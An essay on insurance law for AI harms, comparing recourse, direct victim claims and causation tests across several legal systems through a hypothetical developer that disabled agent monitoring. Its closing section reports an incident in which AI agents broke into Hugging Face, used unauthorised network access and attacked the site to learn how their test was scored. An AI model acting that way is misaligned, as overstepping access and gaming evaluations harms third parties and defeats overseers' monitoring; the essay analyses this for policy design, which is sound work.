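AG Pfaffenhofen's *Regressanspruch, Unfallflucht* (2024), a Bavarian local court case, shows how recourse works. A taxi driver hit a man on a zebra crossing at an airport and drove away. The police did not question him until three days later, by which time nobody could establish whether he had been drinking. The taxi firm's insurer paid the victim €2,872.60 and sued the driver. The driver had to prove that leaving the scene had made no difference to the insurer, and he failed. The court ordered him to repay the full amount, with interest and some of the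 insurer's legal costs.

Even if the victim had suffered lifelong injuries costing €1 million, the driver would have owed the insurer little more, because the policy capped what the insurer could recover. The cap was €2,500 for breaches of duty after an accident, or €5,000 if the breach was deliberate and particularly serious. Maier (2015), in *Versicherungsrechtliche Konsequenzen der Unfallflucht*, traces both limits to the federal regulation on compulsory motor insurance and gives leaving an injured person behind as an example of a breach serious enough for the higher one. The regulation also sets a €5,000 limit for breaches before an accident, such as driving while drunk. What Developer A did is closer to this kind of breach.

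One likely reason legislatures cap recourse against a driver who broke the rules is that compulsory insurance protects the driver as well as the victim. He paid for protection from ruinous claims, and unlimited recourse would remove it for a single lapse. A cap also keeps the penalty closer to the driver's fault, since the same lapse might cause €3,000 of damage or €3 million. Finally, most drivers could pay €5,000 but few could pay €1 million, so unlimited recourse would bankrupt many people and bring in little extra money.

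These reasons apply less well to an AI company. Its shareholders have limited liability, so they would not lose their homes even if recourse against the company were unlimited. They can also spread their money across many companies, which a driver cannot do with his career. But luck affects developers at least as much as drivers, and a cap on recourse might still be sensible if the state needed the company to keep operating.

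A legislature can also limit which breaches allow the insurer to recover from the policyholder. An Austrian rule, reproduced by JUSLINE, allows a motor insurer to impose only certain duties that apply before an accident, including carrying no more than the permitted number of passengers, holding the right licence and not driving while drunk. A regulator could publish a similar list for AI, so that developers would know which breaches could cost them billions.

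### American lorries and the insurer as surety

The American rules for lorry operators resemble an AI scheme more closely in that the policyholders are companies with a federal safety regulator. Under *Minimum Levels of Financial Responsibility for Motor Carriers*, part of the federal regulations, an operator may not run a lorry until it has the required cover. The minimum is $750,000 for ordinary freight carried between states and $5 million for some of the most dangerous cargoes. The regulations' stated purpose is to give operators a further incentive to drive and maintain their lorries safely.

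Most operators comply through a form called MCS-90, the *Endorsement for Motor Carrier Policies of Insurance for Public Liability*, which the insurer attaches to the policy. In it, the insurer agrees to pay any final judgment against the operator for negligent driving or maintenance, up to the stated limit. The insurer must pay even if the policy's conditions would otherwise excuse it, and even if the operator has breached them or gone bankrupt. The policy's terms still bind the operator, which must reimburse the insurer for any payment the insurer would not have owed without the endorsement.

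This design is simpler than the British list. The form overrides every condition, so the insurer cannot avoid paying by adding one that the legislature failed to foresee. That is a considerable advantage for AI, where safety practices change from year to year.

The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit examined the nature of the insurer's promise in *Carolina Casualty Insurance Company v. Yeates* (2009). Tymer Yeates had been severely injured in a head-on collision with a lorry belonging to Bingham Livestock. State Farm insured the lorry and paid its full limit of $750,000. Bingham also had a policy with Carolina Casualty that did not cover the lorry but carried an MCS-90 endorsement for up to $1 million. The court had to decide whether Yeates and his wife could also claim under the endorsement.

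The court overturned its own earlier approach and decided that they could not. It held that under the endorsement the insurer acts as a surety, someone who must pay another person's debt if that person does not. The endorsement applies only if the policy itself does not cover the accident and the operator's other insurance falls short of the federal minimum, which State Farm had already paid. The guarantee therefore secures a basic sum for victims, however badly they are hurt.

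Unlike an ordinary insurer, which expects to bear the losses it covers, a surety expects its customer to repay it, so it has reason to check the customer's finances and ask for collateral. A state that guaranteed payment after a developer's breach would have the same reason to check the developer's finances before a disaster.

The American rules also require an insurer to give the operator 35 days' notice before cancelling the endorsement. If the operator has to register with the federal regulator, the regulator must also get 30 days' notice. A similar rule for AI would let an insurer that discovered disabled monitoring stop covering future risks while still covering people already harmed. It would also alert the regulator that a developer was about to lose its cover.

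### How much insurers get back

An insurer can recover only what the courts award and the policyholder can pay. The taxi driver's insurer recovered everything it had paid, but the amount was small. Maier describes another German insurer that paid €6,243.25 after an accident and sought €5,000 from the driver. It recovered nothing, because he had identified himself when the police arrived and the insurer had lost no evidence through his brief departure.

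A British attempt to recover from a policyholder was less successful. In *Markerstudy Insurance Services Limited* (2024), heard in the County Court at Southend, a Markerstudy company sued a man for £101,159.19, the amount paid to settle claims by the other side after his wife collided with another car. The company alleged that his car had exceeded his policy's limit of 8,000 miles a year. The judge struck out the claim because the wrong company had sued and because the recourse right in section 151 arises only after a judgment, whereas these claims had been settled out of court. He also ordered the company to pay £42,000 plus VAT in costs, though the actual insurer remained free to bring a new claim.

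The judge suggested that Parliament might have required a judgment to stop insurers from settling claims for their own convenience and then recovering the money from a driver whose account they had ignored. A developer asked to repay billions would have the same complaint. But if every victim of an AI disaster had to obtain a judgment first, the courts would have thousands of cases to hear before victims were paid. An AI statute could instead let a court approve settlements after hearing the developer's objections.

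Three cases are too few to show how much motor insurers recover overall. Under the German caps, though, an insurer can recover at most 0.5% of a €1 million claim from an ordinary driver who causes a serious accident. Other drivers' premiums pay for the rest. Motor insurers can absorb this loss because they have millions of customers and serious accidents are mostly independent of one another. A pool of five AI developers has neither advantage, so the amount recovered matters much more.

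### Adapting the motor rules to AI

To apply this approach to AI, a legislature would have to make cover compulsory. Otherwise a careless developer could stay out of the scheme, and its victims would have no insurer to claim from. Trout's and Stetler's proposals already require frontier developers to join or insure. Under the American lorry rules, an operator may rely on its own resources instead of a policy only if the federal regulator has authorised it and rates its safety as satisfactory. A similar rule could let a wealthy developer go without a policy while still facing scrutiny.

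The statute would also need to set the sum guaranteed to victims. If it guaranteed only $15 billion after a breach, Developer A's victims would have to claim the other $15 billion from the company. They would share its $9 billion with the bondholders and the payers seeking reimbursement, and would recover $3.75 billion of it. Their total of $18.75 billion would be much more than the $7.5 billion they receive if every layer refuses to pay, but far less than the $30 billion they are owed. The guaranteed sum would need regular increases because of inflation, which has removed most of the value of the American minimum of $750,000 since it was set in 1985.

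Motor law offers less guidance on which kinds of harm to cover. Its guarantees are for injury and physical damage, and the MCS-90 form defines property damage as damage to "tangible property". An AI agent that corrupted a thousand companies' data might cause neither. If a legislature copied the motor definitions, it would exclude much of the harm people fear from AI, but if it covered every financial loss, nobody could estimate how much it was guaranteeing.

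The statute should probably follow the American model and prevent the insurer from using any breach or false statement by the developer as a defence against victims. It would have to bind the industry pool and the state as well, because the insurer cannot pay beyond its own layer unless they reimburse it. A narrow exception could remain for people who knowingly took part in the breach, such as a business customer that asked Developer A to switch off the monitoring. The equivalent in motor insurance is the exception for passengers who knew the car was stolen.

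The state also needs its own right of recourse. A motor insurer has a contract with the driver, but a state that reinsures an insurer normally has none with the developer. The statute would have to give the state a direct claim against the developer for its share, and specify whether the developer's parent company could also be liable. The British rule for uninsured drivers could be adapted for stolen models. If thieves copied a developer's model and used it to cause harm, the insurer would pay the victims and pursue the thieves. It could pursue the developer only if the developer had allowed the use.

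The most serious practical objection is that private insurers may refuse to sell such policies. They would have to pay even when the customer had deceived them, and then try to recover the money from a company that might be insolvent. Specialist AI policies are already capped at about $50 million per customer, and terms that are harsher for insurers could shrink the market further. Public reinsurance partly answers this objection by limiting the insurer's own share, which is $0.5 billion in Developer A's case. But the industry and the state then bear most of the risk that the developer will not repay.

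### Developer A under payment with recourse

Under this rule, the insurer, the pool and the state pay Developer A's victims the full $30 billion and take over their claims against the developer. Developer A's total debts are unchanged, so each creditor again receives 25 cents on the dollar. The payers recover $7.5 billion and bear the other $22.5 billion, the bondholders receive $1.5 billion, and the shareholders receive nothing.

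The statute would have to specify how they divide the recovered money. The table compares dividing it in proportion to what each paid with giving the state first claim.

| Payer | Paid to victims | Net cost, shared in proportion | Net cost, state recovers first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurer | $0.5 billion | $0.375 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Industry pool | $14.5 billion | $10.875 billion | $14.5 billion |
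| The state | $15 billion | $11.25 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Total | $30 billion | $22.5 billion | $22.5 billion |

Giving the state priority cuts its net cost by a third, from $11.25 billion to $7.5 billion. But the pool, which includes four developers that did nothing wrong, then bears its entire layer. The developers might accept this in return for a state guarantee. The arrangement would also give them a stronger reason to watch one another's safety practices, if the scheme's rules let them see enough to do so.

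Developer A's shareholders and bondholders lose exactly as much as they would if no layer paid. Paying victims first and then recovering the money from the developer therefore deters the breach as strongly as refusing to pay, and the victims receive $22.5 billion more.

Defenders of refusal can reply that the two threats are equal only in theory. An insurer that refuses a claim keeps its money, whereas one that seeks recourse has to sue, prove the breach and collect. The state might also forgive the debt of a company it considered important. Defenders can also argue that this rule makes taxpayers and rival developers, who are innocent too, pay for Developer A's breach.

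The last point is true, but the payers are better placed than the victims to bear the loss, because they chose or accepted the risk beforehand, could charge for it, and could demand evidence that the monitoring was running. The doubts about enforcement are more serious and are a reason for the statute to make recourse automatic and limit the state's power to waive it.

A German-style cap on recourse would change who pays. Developer A can repay up to $3 billion without leaving its bondholders short, so recourse up to that amount all comes from the shareholders. Above $3 billion, the shareholders' stake is gone and any further recovery comes from the bondholders. If a statute capped recourse at $1 billion, the shareholders would keep $2 billion even though Developer A had switched off the monitoring.

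## Victims' direct claims against the insurer of an insolvent developer

Before 1930, British victims could lose most of the insurance money even when the policyholder had kept every condition. The insurer paid the policyholder, and if the policyholder was bankrupt, all its creditors shared the payment. *Third Parties* (Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, 2001) cites two cases reported in 1928 as examples.

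Suppose a company had $1 million of liability cover and no other assets, and owed $1 million to a woman it had injured and $9 million to its bank. When the insurer paid the $1 million, she received $100,000 of it and the bank received $900,000.

Developer A's bondholders could gain in the same way. Suppose the company had kept its monitoring on, so that its policy paid, but the state had offered no third layer and the cover stopped at $15 billion. With the company's own $9 billion, there would be $24 billion to meet $36 billion of debts. The victims would receive $20 billion and the bondholders $4 billion. If the insurance money went only to the victims, they would receive $15 billion from the insurer and $6.4 billion from the company, and the bondholders would receive $2.6 billion.

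### The British Acts of 1930 and 2010

Parliament dealt with the problem in the *Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 1930*. When a policyholder became insolvent, its rights against the insurer passed to the victim, so the insurance money went to her instead of being shared among all the creditors. The Act also cancelled any policy term that ended the cover, or changed the parties' rights, because of the insolvency. Otherwise insurers could have avoided paying by writing policies that ended on bankruptcy.

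The right was slow to use. A victim had to prove the policyholder's liability, and its amount, before she could sue the insurer. If the company had been removed from the companies register, she might first have to get it restored to sue it. Courts had also held that she had no right to information about the policy until she had proved liability, as the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission complained. She could therefore spend years suing an insolvent company without knowing what insurance it had.

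The *Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010*, in force since August 2016, lets a victim sue an insolvent developer's insurer without also suing the developer, and resolve everything in one case. She must still prove that the developer is liable to her, and for how much, and that the policy covers that liability. The insurer can generally use any defence the developer would have had, such as the victim's contributory negligence. Before deciding whether to sue, she can ask the insurer or a broker for the policy's terms, whether the insurer has denied cover, and how much of the policy limit has already gone to other claimants, and they have 28 days to answer.

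The limit would matter a great deal after a disaster with thousands of victims. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission considered sharing an inadequate policy among victims in proportion to their claims, but rejected this as complex, slow and costly, and kept the first come, first served rule. If Developer A had a $30 billion policy and caused $40 billion of losses, the quickest victims could recover everything, and the slowest would have only a claim against an insolvent company. Large businesses with lawyers on hand would probably be among the quickest.

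### Which policy defences the victim inherits

The victim takes over the policyholder's claim, including its defects. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission quote a judge in a 1967 case who said that the victim cannot "pick out the plums and leave the duff behind". If the insurer could have avoided the policy because of a false statement, or refused the policyholder's claim because of a broken condition, it can do the same when the victim claims.

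The 2010 Act makes three exceptions, which the Ministry of Justice's *Explanatory Notes* (2010) describe as protection against technical defences. The first lets the victim fulfil a condition herself, for example by notifying the insurer of the claim within the policy's time limit. The second removes the policyholder's duty to give the insurer information and assistance if the policyholder has died or been dissolved. The third cancels most clauses that require the policyholder to pay the victim before the insurer pays.

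These exceptions would do little for Developer A's victims. They could notify the insurer on the company's behalf, but they could not fix its past failure to run monitoring. The exception for information and assistance might not apply either, because an insolvent company still exists while an administrator runs it. If its engineers had left and nobody could find the logs, the insurer might have a further ground for refusing to pay. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission expected administrators to cooperate, since the other creditors would lose if the victims had to claim against the company instead. That is a good reason to cooperate, but even a cooperative administrator could not provide missing logs.

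An insurer may also deduct unpaid premiums and other sums that the policyholder owes it under the policy. This could undermine a right of recourse, because if Developer A's policy required it to reimburse the insurer after a breach, the insurer might try to subtract that debt from what it paid the victims. British law on employers' insurance allows an insurer to demand reimbursement from the employer after paying an injured employee, but not to reduce the employee's payment. An AI statute would need the same rule.

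The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission asked whether the law should go further and restrict insurers' defences where insurance was compulsory, or where someone had died or been injured. Few of the people they consulted agreed. Most thought that a victim who took over a policyholder's claim should be subject to the same insurance law as the policyholder, including its imperfections. This position is reasonable for voluntary insurance, where the insurer set its price expecting the conditions to bind, but much weaker where the state requires the insurance in order to protect victims.

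### Pay-first clauses

Shipowners mostly insure their liabilities through protection and indemnity clubs, which are mutual insurers owned by the shipowners. The clubs' rules usually contain a pay-first clause. In the two cases known as *The Fanti* and *The Padre Island*, the clubs promised to indemnify members for claims that they "shall have become liable to pay and shall in fact have paid", according to Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's report of *Firma C-Trade S.A. v. Newcastle Protection & Indemnity Association*. Owners of lost or damaged cargo sued the clubs under the 1930 Act over claims that insolvent shipowners had not paid and never would.

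*Direct action against P&I clubs* (Hjalmarsson, 2008) describes how the courts disagreed. The Court of Appeal sided with the cargo owners. It disregarded the condition because, once the claim had passed to the cargo owners, the condition required them to pay themselves, which was impossible. One judge warned that otherwise any liability insurer could "drive a coach and horses through the Act" by adding such a clause.

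In 1990, the House of Lords ruled for the clubs. A shipowner that had not paid the cargo owners had no right to money from its club before the insolvency, so it had no such right to pass on to them. The clause also did not break the rule against terms that change the parties' rights on insolvency, because it had applied from the first day of the policy and insolvency only made it impossible to satisfy.

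Lord Goff was reassured by the clubs' statement that they did not enforce the pay-first clause in cases of death or injury, and he warned other insurers against copying it. But only one other judge joined his opinion, and Hjalmarsson describes a later dispute in which an insurer that was apparently not a mutual listed a pay-first clause among its defences after an oil rig worker's death. An arbitrator found that insurer not liable to the shipowners, but the ground for that decision is not publicly known. Victims of an AI disaster would be unwise to rely on insurers choosing not to enforce such a clause when billions of dollars were at stake.

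The 2010 Act now cancels pay-first clauses after a transfer, except that marine insurers may still use them against claims for anything other than death or injury. After the ship *Solomon Trader* ran aground in 2019, arbitrators awarded more than $47 million against its insolvent charterer, according to Browne Jacobson's *MS Amlin court win sets major precedent on pay first clauses*. The policy covered the charterer only if it paid the claim first. The Court of Appeal upheld that clause in 2025, as CMS's *MS Amlin Marine NV v King Trader Limited & Ors* reports. The marine exception would not apply to an AI developer's ordinary liability policy. But in a country without a similar Act, a pay-first clause could leave victims unpaid even if the developer had met all its safety conditions.

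### Inherited and independent claims

Alternatively, the law can give the victim her own claim, which does not depend on what the insurer owes the policyholder. The 1992 International Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage does this. It requires the owner of a ship carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil as cargo to insure against pollution damage, and lets anyone who suffers such damage sue the insurer directly. The insurer can dispute the owner's liability and rely on the convention's cap on damages, but it cannot use the defences it would have had against the owner under the policy, such as a false statement or an unpaid premium. Its only defence based on the owner's behaviour is that the owner's own wilful misconduct caused the damage.

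Later maritime treaties on bunker oil, hazardous cargo, passengers and wrecks also combine compulsory insurance with direct claims, as Hjalmarsson shows. Lord Goff observed in 1990 that Parliament overrides pay-first clauses where it makes insurance compulsory. British motor insurers' duty to pay despite a driver's breach operates alongside the 2010 Act, according to i-law's *Third party victim's right of direct action against insurers*.

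However, shipping is only partial evidence that insurers can tolerate independent claims. Pollution made up about 5% of the clubs' claims when Hjalmarsson wrote, whereas an AI developer's insurer would face independent claims on all its compulsory cover for that developer.

A victim who has the right to sue the insurer directly can still lose because of the policyholder's breach. Louisiana long allowed injured people to sue a wrongdoer's insurer whether or not the wrongdoer was insolvent. An amendment that took effect in August 2024 limited this right to listed situations, including the policyholder's bankruptcy or insolvency. Developer A's victims could therefore still sue its insurer there. But the statute makes their claim subject to the policy's lawful conditions and to the defences the insurer would have against the policyholder, so they could lose because the monitoring was off.

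German law has a similar limit outside compulsory insurance. Section 110 of the Insurance Contract Act gives the victim of an insolvent policyholder a priority right over the policyholder's claim on its insurer, much as a mortgage gives a bank priority over a house. In OLG München's *CMR-Haftpflichtversicherung* (2025), thieves stole electronics worth €71,157 on the way from London to Berlin, and the haulier responsible became insolvent. Another insurer, which had compensated the main contractor and taken over its claim, sought €76,356.97 plus interest from the haulier's liability insurer.

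The Munich appeal court announced that it intended to reject the liability insurer's appeal. Section 110 allowed the claimant to collect the insurance money for itself, and an earlier judgment on the haulier's liability bound the insurer. But the court rejected on their merits the insurer's arguments that the haulier had increased the risk and reported the theft late. The claimant's priority kept the money from other creditors, but the policy's conditions still applied. The process was also slow, since the theft happened in 2011 and the court issued its ruling in August 2025.

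### When a lower layer is missing

Even an insurer that has promised to pay despite a breach may owe nothing if the loss falls below its layer. In the Fifth Circuit's *Wells v. Gulf Insurance Co.* (2007), Jason Wells was hurt in an accident involving a lorry operated by Builder's Transport. The company had agreed to bear the first $1 million of any claim itself, as federal rules allowed. Reliance covered the next layer, up to $3.782 million, and Gulf covered the layer above that.

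Wells won $417,771, but Builder's Transport was bankrupt and a court had declared the insurer Reliance insolvent. He sued Gulf, whose policy included the MCS-90 form, which obliges a lorry operator's insurer to pay despite a breach. The trial court held that Gulf, as the first solvent insurer, had to pay from the first dollar.

The Fifth Circuit reversed this decision. The form overrides some policy terms, such as those on which vehicles are covered, but it preserves the policy's monetary limits, and Gulf had never agreed to pay the first $1 million. The law also had not required Gulf to attach the form, because the operator's self-insurance already satisfied the federal minimum. Wells therefore recovered nothing from Gulf. In an earlier case against the same operator, the claimant had collected only $1.2 million of a $3.2 million judgment, because Builder's Transport was supposed to pay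 the rest.

The same gap could arise under public reinsurance. If a statute let Developer A's victims claim from the state only for "its layer", the state would owe nothing until total losses passed $15 billion. A victim with a $400,000 claim could not tell whether her loss fell above or below that threshold, because it applies to all victims' losses combined.

### Claiming from the state as reinsurer

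The 2010 Act does not give victims a claim on a reinsurer, because it expressly excludes liabilities that an insurer incurs under its own policies. If Developer A's insurer became insolvent, the victims would not acquire the insurer's claims on the industry pool or the state.

A cut-through clause can fill this gap. It typically requires the reinsurer to pay someone further down the chain if the insurer becomes insolvent. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission noted in 2001 that recent English legislation on contracts might allow a policyholder to enforce such a clause. But Developer A is the policyholder, so a clause in its favour might send the money to its bondholders as well as its victims. The clause should therefore name the victims. Even then, the state and the insurer might agree to change it, and the state might keep its defences under the contract.

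The wording on when the state pays also needs care. If the state promised to reimburse only what Developer A's insurer had already paid, the insurer would have to pay claims above its first layer before collecting from the state, and it would have no capital to pay them with. In *Charter Reinsurance v Fagan*, a case that Hjalmarsson contrasts with *The Fanti*, the House of Lords avoided that result by reading "sums actually paid" to mean sums for which the insurer had become liable. A statute could explicitly require the state to pay once the insurer is liable, so that victims would not have to litigate the point.

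To protect victims fully, the statute would have to give them their own claim against the state, because a claim made through the reinsurance contract would fail if the insurer lawfully avoided the underlying policy. The statute would also have to stop the state from relying on the developer's breach, or the insurer's breach of the reinsurance contract, to refuse payment. In the United States, it would need to include the federal government's consent to be sued, since the government is otherwise largely immune.

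The *Wells* problem requires a further rule. The state, or one insurer acting for it, could pay each valid claim from the first dollar and then collect from the lower layers. The payment would have to cancel the state's matching debt to the insurer, or the insurer's liquidator might demand the same money from the state again. If losses exceeded the total cover, paying victims in proportion to their claims would be fairer than paying whoever sued first.

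Such a state would be more like a guarantor than a reinsurer, and governments may resist that. It would bear the risk that the lower layers failed, and it would have to assess thousands of claims or pay someone to do so. But a victim would still have to prove her loss and Developer A's liability, so the state could contest a false or inflated claim.

### Developer A's victims under each kind of claim

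The table assumes that the breach gives the insurer a good defence under the policy, and that anyone who pays the victims can claim the money back from Developer A.

| Victims' right | From insurer, pool and state | From Developer A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited claim | $0 | $7.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Independent claim on the state's layer only | $15 billion | $3.75 billion | $18.75 billion |
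| Independent claim on all three layers | $30 billion | $0 | $30 billion |
| Independent claim on all three layers, defeated by wilful misconduct | $0 | $7.5 billion | $7.5 billion |

Victims who inherit the developer's claim against its insurer receive no more than they would if no layer of cover paid. They have priority over the developer's other creditors for any insurance money, but the insurer owes none because of the developer's breach.

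The last row is a real risk for Developer A's victims because the company itself switched off the monitoring. Whether that was wilful misconduct would depend on who decided to do it and what they knew about the danger. A fault in the monitoring software would probably not qualify, but a decision by directors who had read warnings about the agents might. Victims would then have less protection when the developer's conduct was worse.

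If an insurer avoids paying oil pollution victims by proving the shipowner's wilful misconduct, the victims can claim from a separate compensation fund. Unless an AI scheme has a similar fund, the legislature should not allow this defence against victims' claims. Whoever pays the victims should be able to raise the developer's misconduct only when seeking recourse from the developer.

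## Requiring proof that the breach caused the loss

Developer A switched off its monitoring, but the disaster might have happened anyway. If its agents did all the damage within seconds, no engineer could have acted on an alert in time, and making the company repay $30 billion would punish it for a breach that harmed nobody. Several legal systems have therefore adopted some form of middle position, in which the policyholder loses its cover, or faces recourse, only if its breach contributed to the loss.

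The best argument for requiring proof of causation is that the insurer set the premium on the assumption that Developer A would monitor its agents, and agreed to bear whatever risk remained. A loss that would have happened even with monitoring is part of that remaining risk, so the insurer should pay for it. A causal test also avoids the weakness of the old English rule on warranties, under which a policyholder that had already lost its cover had little insurance reason to keep its other promises.

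i-law illustrates the strict alternative with *Vesta v Butcher*. The owner of a fish farm had promised to keep a 24-hour watch and was not doing so when a storm struck. A watchman would have made no difference to the damage, but under the English rule of the time the breach defeated such a claim anyway. In fact Norwegian law governed the owner's policy and required a causal link, so his insurer had to pay. Its London reinsurers then invoked the missing watch themselves. In 1989 the House of Lords made them pay, because it read the two contracts as meant to match. A state's reinsurance contract might not match the insurer's policy so neatly. If the policy had a causal test and the state's contract did not, the insurer could owe victims money that the state had no duty to reimburse.

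### The British, German and Australian tests

Under section 11 of the British *Insurance Act 2015*, a policyholder that broke a term keeps its cover if it shows that the breach "could not have increased the risk of the loss which actually occurred". The Act's official notes give the example of a building with the wrong type of window lock. If a flood damages the building, the lock could not have mattered and the insurer should pay. But the notes add that the insurer can refuse to pay if the breach might have made the loss more likely, even if it did not in fact contribute to the loss.

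Section 11 is also limited to terms that tend to reduce the risk of a particular kind of loss, or of loss at a particular time or place, and it excludes terms "defining the risk as a whole". The notes give a ban on using a vehicle commercially as a likely example of an excluded term. Developer A's insurer might therefore write a policy that covers only "agents under continuous monitoring" and argue that this defines the whole risk. CPB Law's *Oversea Chinese Banking Corp Ltd v ArgoGlobal* (2026) reports that English courts have not settled the question, and advises insurers that need certainty to consider contracting out of section 11. An AI statute that adopted the British test would have to block both that argument and contracting out.

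Under section 28 of the German Insurance Contract Act, a contract may release the insurer entirely if the policyholder breaches a duty deliberately, but gross negligence only lets the insurer reduce the payment according to how serious the fault was. Under section 28(3), the insurer must still pay to the extent that the breach affected neither the loss nor anyone's ability to establish what happened and what the insurer owed. The policyholder has to prove this, and cannot use section 28(3) at all if the breach was fraudulent. The taxi driver who left the scene of his accident failed to prove it because nobody could tell afterwards whether he had been drinking. A developer that didn't carry out the required monitoring, and so had no logs, could fail in the same way even if monitoring would not have prevented the loss.

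CMS's *Insurance law and regulation in Germany* describes a similar causal rule for policyholders that increase the insured risk. Under German law, the insurer must also pay if it did not cancel the contract within a month. A similar deadline would push an AI insurer to act promptly when it notices that a developer has disabled monitoring.

The Australian test, section 54 of the Insurance Contracts Act 1984, applies to acts and omissions after the contract was made. According to the text on AustLII, the insurer may refuse a claim if the breach could reasonably be regarded as capable of causing or contributing to an insured loss, but it must still pay for any part of the loss that the policyholder proves the breach did not cause. If the breach could not reasonably be regarded that way, the insurer must pay the claim, less an amount that fairly represents the damage to its interests. The insurer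 also cannot rely on a breach that was necessary to protect people or property. That exception might help a developer that disconnected its monitoring because intruders were using it to reach other systems.

| Test | What the policyholder must prove | If the breach caused only part of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, section 11 | The breach could not have increased the risk of this loss | The section does not provide for part payment |
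| Germany, section 28(3) | The breach affected neither the loss nor the means of establishing it | The insurer pays the unaffected part |
| Australia, section 54 | The breach caused none of the loss, or only part of it | The insurer pays the rest |

In Australia, the policyholder has to prove that the breach did not cause the loss only if the breach was capable of causing such a loss. Apart from that exception, all three tests put the burden on the policyholder. That seems right for AI, because the developer holds the logs and the model and employs the people who ran the system. If the state had to prove causation, a developer that kept no records would be the hardest to pursue.

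### Three breaches by an AI developer

Suppose first that Developer A's agents did $24 billion of damage within ten minutes, before anyone could have responded to an alert. They did the other $6 billion over the next two days, which working monitoring would have prevented. If Developer A can prove this timeline, a German or Australian insurer may refuse only the $6 billion. A British insurer may be able to refuse all $30 billion. Developer A would have to show that the breach could not have increased the risk of "the loss", and it could not show this if a court treated the $30 billion as a single loss.

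An English judgment of 2024, published by The National Archives, suggests that a developer could also lose its cover over a seemingly harmless breach, such as a late audit report. The oil trader MOK had claimed for a cargo of blended petrol that proved unfit for sale when it reached Yemen. HSF Kramer's *First case on section 11 Insurance Act 2015* explains that MOK was suing the reinsurers directly under a cut-through clause. The policy required someone to inspect the port's pipelines and certify that they were clean. A surveyor inspected them, but nobody issued a certificate until March 2023, years after the loss.

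MOK lost for other reasons, and the judge added that the missing certificate would have defeated the claim too. On this reading, section 11 concerns the effect of complying with the whole term. Inspecting pipelines can reduce the risk of contamination, so the reinsurers could rely on the breach even though a certificate could not have kept water out of the cargo. HSF Kramer comments that some may find this hard to reconcile with the purpose of section 11. Later courts need not follow the judge's remark, since the decision did not depend on it.

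Suppose a single clause required a developer to commission an independent audit and file the report by 31 March. The developer commissioned the audit on time but filed the report in May. Its insurer could try to refuse a claim for a loss in April by arguing that audits reduce risk. The late filing should not affect a claim for a loss in June, because late compliance generally remedies a missed deadline under the British Act. The scheme could avoid the April problem by putting the audit and the filing in separate terms.

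A German court would ask whether filing the report on time would have changed anything, and it probably wouldn't have if the auditors found no faults. In Australia the insurer would probably have to pay the claim, minus whatever the delay cost it, such as the higher premium it would have charged after reading the report. If the insurer could show that it would have cancelled the cover, it might owe nothing.

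Causation is hardest to prove when the developer skipped a required evaluation, because investigators have to guess what it would have found, how the developer would have responded, and whether that response would have prevented the loss. If the developer instead failed to monitor its agents, investigators can at least study what the agents did and estimate when monitoring would have triggered an alert.

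Suppose experts think there is a 60% chance that the test would have revealed the danger, a 50% chance that the developer would then have held back the model to fix it, and a 50% chance that the fix would have worked. Multiplying these gives a 15% chance that the test would have prevented the disaster. Courts do not usually reason this way, but the example shows how much the legal standards differ. In Britain a 15% chance is enough for the insurer to refuse to pay, because the breach could have increased the risk. An Australian court decides on the balance of probabilities, so the developer should win if there is an 85% chance that the breach did not cause the loss. A German judge must ordinarily be left with no reasonable doubt, so 85% might not be enough.

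Requiring proof that the breach caused the loss favours developers with bad habits. A company that skipped a required test could argue that it routinely ignored test results and would have ignored this one, so skipping the test made no difference. A statute should rule out that argument by presuming that the developer would have acted properly on the result.

Australia's highest court has dealt with skipped tests, though in an easier case. Hunt & Hunt's *Section 54* describes the case of Highway Hauliers, which carried freight between Western Australia and the eastern states. Its policy with Lloyd's underwriters excluded accidents involving drivers who had not passed a particular assessment, and two of its lorries crashed with untested drivers. In 2014 the High Court of Australia held that section 54 applied and that the insurers had to pay. But the insurers had accepted that the missing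 tests did not contribute to the accidents, so the court did not have to decide how the drivers would have scored. A frontier developer's insurer would be unlikely to concede that a skipped test did not contribute to the loss.

Section 54 has a gap here as well. The i-law discussion warns that a court might treat a term as a precondition for cover to begin. If that precondition was not met, the policy would never have covered the risk, and the causal test would not apply. For example, if cover started only once a model had passed its evaluation, a developer that skipped the evaluation might have no cover even for a loss that the evaluation could not have prevented.

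### What investigators established about the Hugging Face incident

In August 2026 OpenAI and a team of outside researchers published separate reports on how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Together the reports give some idea of the evidence a causal test would need, although neither was written to settle an insurance claim.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) addresses a question very close to Developer A's. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it was not running them on the evaluations in which the incident began. It later examined the records with its monitoring tools and concluded that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It also compared test conditions and found that the instructions and software surrounding its public product could reduce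 the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

Few courts deciding an insurance dispute would have evidence this direct, yet it does not prove that monitoring would have prevented the breach. OpenAI describes its current monitoring system, which it improved using what it learned from the investigation, so the version available in July might have done worse. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. By OpenAI's account, an internal team noticed some of the agents' unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, but the people who led the response to a related security incident in July did not grasp its significance. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the company learned of the breach only about a week after it happened.

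This evidence would almost certainly let an insurer refuse a claim under the British test, since missing monitoring could have increased the risk. Under the Australian test, the developer could argue that its staff would have missed the alert as well, though a court might not be sympathetic. OpenAI also identified other causes, including training that had rewarded cheating and tasks that may have been impossible. A causal test therefore has to require only that the breach contributed to the loss, because hardly any breach would be the sole cause.

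For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored, which corrected the common account that the agents were trying to get the answers. The investigators could say much more about what the agents did than about which safeguard would have stopped them.

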